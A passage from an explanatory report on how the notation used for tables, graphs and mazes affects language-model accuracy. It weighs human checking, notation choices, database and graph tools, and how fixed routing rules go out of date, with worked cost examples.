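Testing several notations can also show that notation is not the problem. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) examined systems that search a collection for the table that can answer a question. One system ranked the right table first only 19% to 26% of the time across six formats, two of which turned every row into a sentence. It had difficulty distinguishing the right table from closely related ones, so rewriting the tables would not have helped.

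For small models, the extra runs take little time. Ma and colleagues needed 9 to 17 minutes on one graphics card for each model's 3,000 prompts. Larger models can take much longer. Herbst and colleagues measured 31.7 seconds per graph problem for gpt-oss-120B on a single, more powerful card, so running 3,000 problems one after another would take about 26 hours.

### Keeping the rest of the test fixed

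A comparison of notations is only useful if the rest of the prompt stays the same. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that placing the instruction before or after the input changed accuracy at classifying single sentences by up to 47 percentage points, more than any change of model in the study. The paper recommends publishing the exact prompt template and keeping the model's full answers, so that others can rescore them if the scoring program handles one format badly. This would have been useful in several of the table and maze studies.

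The harness needs the same treatment, since it changed scores on ARC-AGI-3 by tens of points. But there is disagreement about which harness to hold constant. ARC Prize originally chose a generic one so that all models would face the same conditions. OpenAI recommends relying on tests that use its own products' settings, because those match what customers get.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives sensible guidance on this in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Scoring should be identical for all models, but how far prompts and settings may differ should depend on the purpose of the test. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do may adapt the prompt to it, and should then document every change and its effect. The guidance builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards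 agency, which invited comments until the end of March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

For tables, a buyer comparing two models could test both on the same set of notations, then test each again with its best notation and usual harness. The first test compares the models more fairly, and the second gives results closer to the performance the buyer will see.

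### When a human check pays for itself

The simplest use of a structural rule is to decide which answers a person should check. In the last section's made-up example, the rule flags 200 of the 1,000 queries, including 60 of the 100 failures. Suppose that a check takes 5 minutes and catches every error, and that each missed error leads to 50 minutes of extra work later.

| Policy | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to missed errors | Total |
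|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 100 × 50 = 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Check everything | 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Check flagged queries | 200 × 5 = 1,000 | 40 × 50 = 2,000 | 3,000 |

If a query has a probability p of failing, checking it saves 50p minutes on average and costs 5. A check is therefore worthwhile when

p > 5/50 = 10%

Checking is worthwhile only for queries that fail more than 10% of the time. The flagged queries fail 30% of the time and the others 5%, so the rule correctly separates the queries worth checking from the rest. The failure rate for all 1,000 together is exactly 10%, so checking everything costs the same as checking nothing.

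Reviewers miss some errors. If they catch only half, the threshold for checking doubles to 20% and the rule's total rises to 4,500 minutes, which is hardly better than not checking. The threshold falls when missed errors are more serious. If each one wastes 500 minutes, anything with more than a 1% chance of failure is worth checking. That includes everything here, so the rule is unnecessary.

Companies that sell AI tools for spreadsheets mostly base their advice on how much an error would matter. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* recommends against using the product for final client documents without human review, or for calculations that matter in an audit without verification. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* tells users to review formulas, calculations and changed cells before relying on them. Anthropic's guidance doesn't mention the number of columns or header levels as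 a reason for caution. Its product links answers to the cells they came from, which should make them quicker to check and so lower the threshold for checking.

### Choosing a notation

A company can also try to prevent errors instead of checking risky answers. Ma and colleagues advise writing tables so that the relation needed for the task stays together. For their small models, this meant listing tall tables by rows and wide ones by columns. The conversion takes a few lines of code and adds almost no tokens. But there is little evidence for leading models, and a company would have to test its own model to find the table shape at which to switch between rows and columns.

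Results for markup generalize even less well. In the six-format comparison by Kim and colleagues, LaTeX was clearly the worst on their artificial tables but came within 0.3 points of HTML on HiTab, a set of real tables with nested headers. They advise testing formats on one's own data with the intended model. Format mattered much more when models had to write tables. Given a description in words, models closely reproduced the original table 96% of the time in HTML but 41% in Markdown, partly because Markdown can't express merged cells.

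Many companies choose a notation to save tokens, but doing so can reduce accuracy. *Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) replaced JSON with two compact notations, TOON and TRON, in systems where a model reads descriptions of software tools and decides which to call. TRON names the fields of similar records once and then lists only their values, like a table with a single header row. With tool calls still in JSON, TRON cut tokens by up to 27%, but the model with the largest saving also lost 14 points of accuracy. Another model gained 3 points. The results can't show whether the losses came from moving labels away from values or from unfamiliar syntax.

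When the models also had to write their tool calls in the new notation, some of the token savings turned into increases. A malformed call forces the model to try again, and one reasoning model used 8% more tokens with TOON and 11% more with TRON than with JSON. Kutschka and Geiger still recommend TRON as a direct replacement for JSON where tokens are expensive. That recommendation seems too strong for the model that lost 14 points. At 50 minutes per missed error, 14 more failures in 100 requests would take up 700 minutes, and a 27% saving on tokens is unlikely to make up for that.

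### Formulas and queries for exact lookups

For an exact lookup, a spreadsheet formula or database query does the matching of rows and columns itself. If the stockroom table is in columns A to C of a sheet, with its headers in the first row, this formula returns the stock of hinges:

```
=XLOOKUP("hinges", A2:A4, C2:C4)
```

It would work just as well with 64 columns. Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* gives the same advice about an Excel function that sends cells to a language model. Microsoft tells users to avoid the function for calculations and for lookups in their own workbook, and to use ordinary formulas such as XLOOKUP instead.

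The function also receives only the cells the user selects, and Google describes a similar limit for the AI function in Google Sheets. If a user selects C2 to C4 but not C1, the model receives three numbers without their header, "Stock", and no notation can supply it.

A model that has to write the query can still make mistakes. McMillan's three groups of models averaged 94% to 96% on direct lookups in a single database table. On the hardest queries, which involved five or more tables, the strongest group averaged 64% and the openly available models 27%. These results support sending direct lookups to a database, but not every question about a table. A wrong query may also return a plausible number with no error message.

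Weaker models can have trouble with the tools themselves. Qwen3-32B got 70.9% of McMillan's queries right when the whole database description was in the prompt, and 48.9% when it had to search files for the description. Someone also has to get the data into a database. This is trivial for a clean export, but if a sheet has nested headers and several unmarked tables, someone first has to work out its structure, which may be the difficult part of the task.

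An imperfect tool can save more time than a perfect human check. Suppose that sending a flagged query to a tool takes one minute and lowers its risk of failure from 30% to 5%. The 200 flagged queries would then take 200 minutes to process, and the 10 remaining errors among them would take 500 minutes at 50 minutes each. With the 2,000 minutes from unflagged errors, the total is 2,700 minutes, compared with 3,000 for checking the flagged queries by hand.

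### Graph tools for path questions

For graphs and mazes, the equivalent is a tool that reads the connections from a database. In *GraphWalk*, Ghandi, Mahyar and Klaiman (2026) gave models ten mazes of 10 by 10 squares, either in full in the prompt or through a tool that lists the open squares next to a given square. Any valid route counted as correct.

| Model | Solved from text | Solved with tools | Seconds from text | Seconds with tools |
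|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 13 | 127 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 72 | 513 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 13 | 277 |
| o3-mini | 10 of 10 | not tested | 47 | not tested |
| o4-mini | 10 of 10 | not tested | 43 | not tested |

The tools greatly improved the results of the two larger GPT-4.1 models but made the waiting time seven to ten times as long. They did not help the smallest model. The tools also supplied each square's straight-line distance to the exit, which helped the models choose a direction.

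On random graphs with up to 100 nodes, tools raised GPT-4.1's score from 21 to 35 correct answers out of 120, but only from 11 to 12 on the 40 questions about paths and distant nodes. Most of the improvement came from filtering connections by their properties. The tools in this study reveal one step at a time, so the model still has to plan the search and remember where it has been. A tool that computes the whole path, like the one in the earlier London network example, leaves much less for the model to get wrong.

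### When a better model makes a rule obsolete

The maze results also show how quickly a rule can go out of date. A company using GPT-4.1 in 2025 would have had good reason to send every 10 by 10 maze to a tool. If it then switched to o4-mini, the rule would have added work without preventing any of the failures in this test. Tools could still be worthwhile on larger problems, so the rule would have needed a new size threshold. On the random graphs, o4-mini's accuracy without tools fell from 49% with up to 100 nodes to 4% with 500, while GPT-4.1's accuracy with tools fell only from 29% to 27%.

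The same can happen to a rule for human checks. Suppose a new model cuts the failure rate among the 200 flagged queries from 30% to 6%, and the rate among the others stays at 5%. Checking the flagged queries still costs 3,000 minutes, because it takes as long to check a correct answer as a wrong one. Checking nothing now costs

(12 + 40) × 50 = 2,600 minutes

The rule is no longer useful, although flagged queries still fail slightly more often than the rest. It would still be useful with a model that only halved both failure rates, because flagged queries would fail 15% of the time, above the 10% threshold. The total time would be 2,000 minutes if flagged queries were checked, compared with 2,500 if nothing were checked.

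A company can use the checks it already makes to learn whether its rule still applies. If reviewers find 15 errors in 250 flagged answers from the new model, the failure rate is 6%, with a 95% interval from about 3.7% to 9.7%, and the company could stop checking. With 6 errors in 100 answers, the rate would be the same but the interval would reach 12.5%, so continuing to check for a while would be safer.

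This only works if the company knows that the model has changed. Microsoft warns that the model behind its COPILOT function will change over time and the same formula may then give different results. Someone who relies on such a product should regularly repeat a small, fixed set of test questions.

Companies can also use a larger model to try to avoid sensitivity to notation. In the graph tests by Herbst and colleagues, accuracy typically varied by 3.5 percentage points between syntaxes for gpt-oss-120B and by 10.5 for the much smaller G1-7B. The larger model took about 26 times as long per problem on one card, or 6 times as long with two cards.

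### What the flags leave out

The best argument for structural rules is that counting columns or header rows takes a fraction of a second and doesn't involve running a model, so a company can choose a notation or tool before paying for an answer. It's also easy to understand why something was flagged. An employee who reads "This sheet has three header rows" knows what to look for and perhaps what to fix, but couldn't learn that from a trained predictor's risk score of 0.3.

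However, the rule in the example misses 40 of the 100 failures, and people can mistake a long list of unflagged answers for a list of safe ones. Models also fail on plain text. *The Wording Effect* (2026) rephrased problems from three benchmarks without changing their meaning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% with the original phrasing. It got only 38.2% of the problems right under every phrasing, and 99.2% under at least one.

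The 38.2% figure overstates the problem for a user who asks each question once. A model with an independent 99% chance of answering each phrasing correctly would get all 100 phrasings right on only 37% of problems. Still, the result shows that harmless rewording can change answers to questions that contain no table or graph, and a rule that counts columns would flag none of these questions.

I would not reject structural rules for this reason, but the company should use a flag only to decide which answers to check first, not to conclude anything about the others. It also needs to check some unflagged answers at random, because otherwise it can't notice if their failure rate rises above 10%. In the example, checking 100 of them takes 500 minutes and catches about 5 errors, which saves 250 minutes, so the company spends a net 250 minutes to find out what the rule misses.
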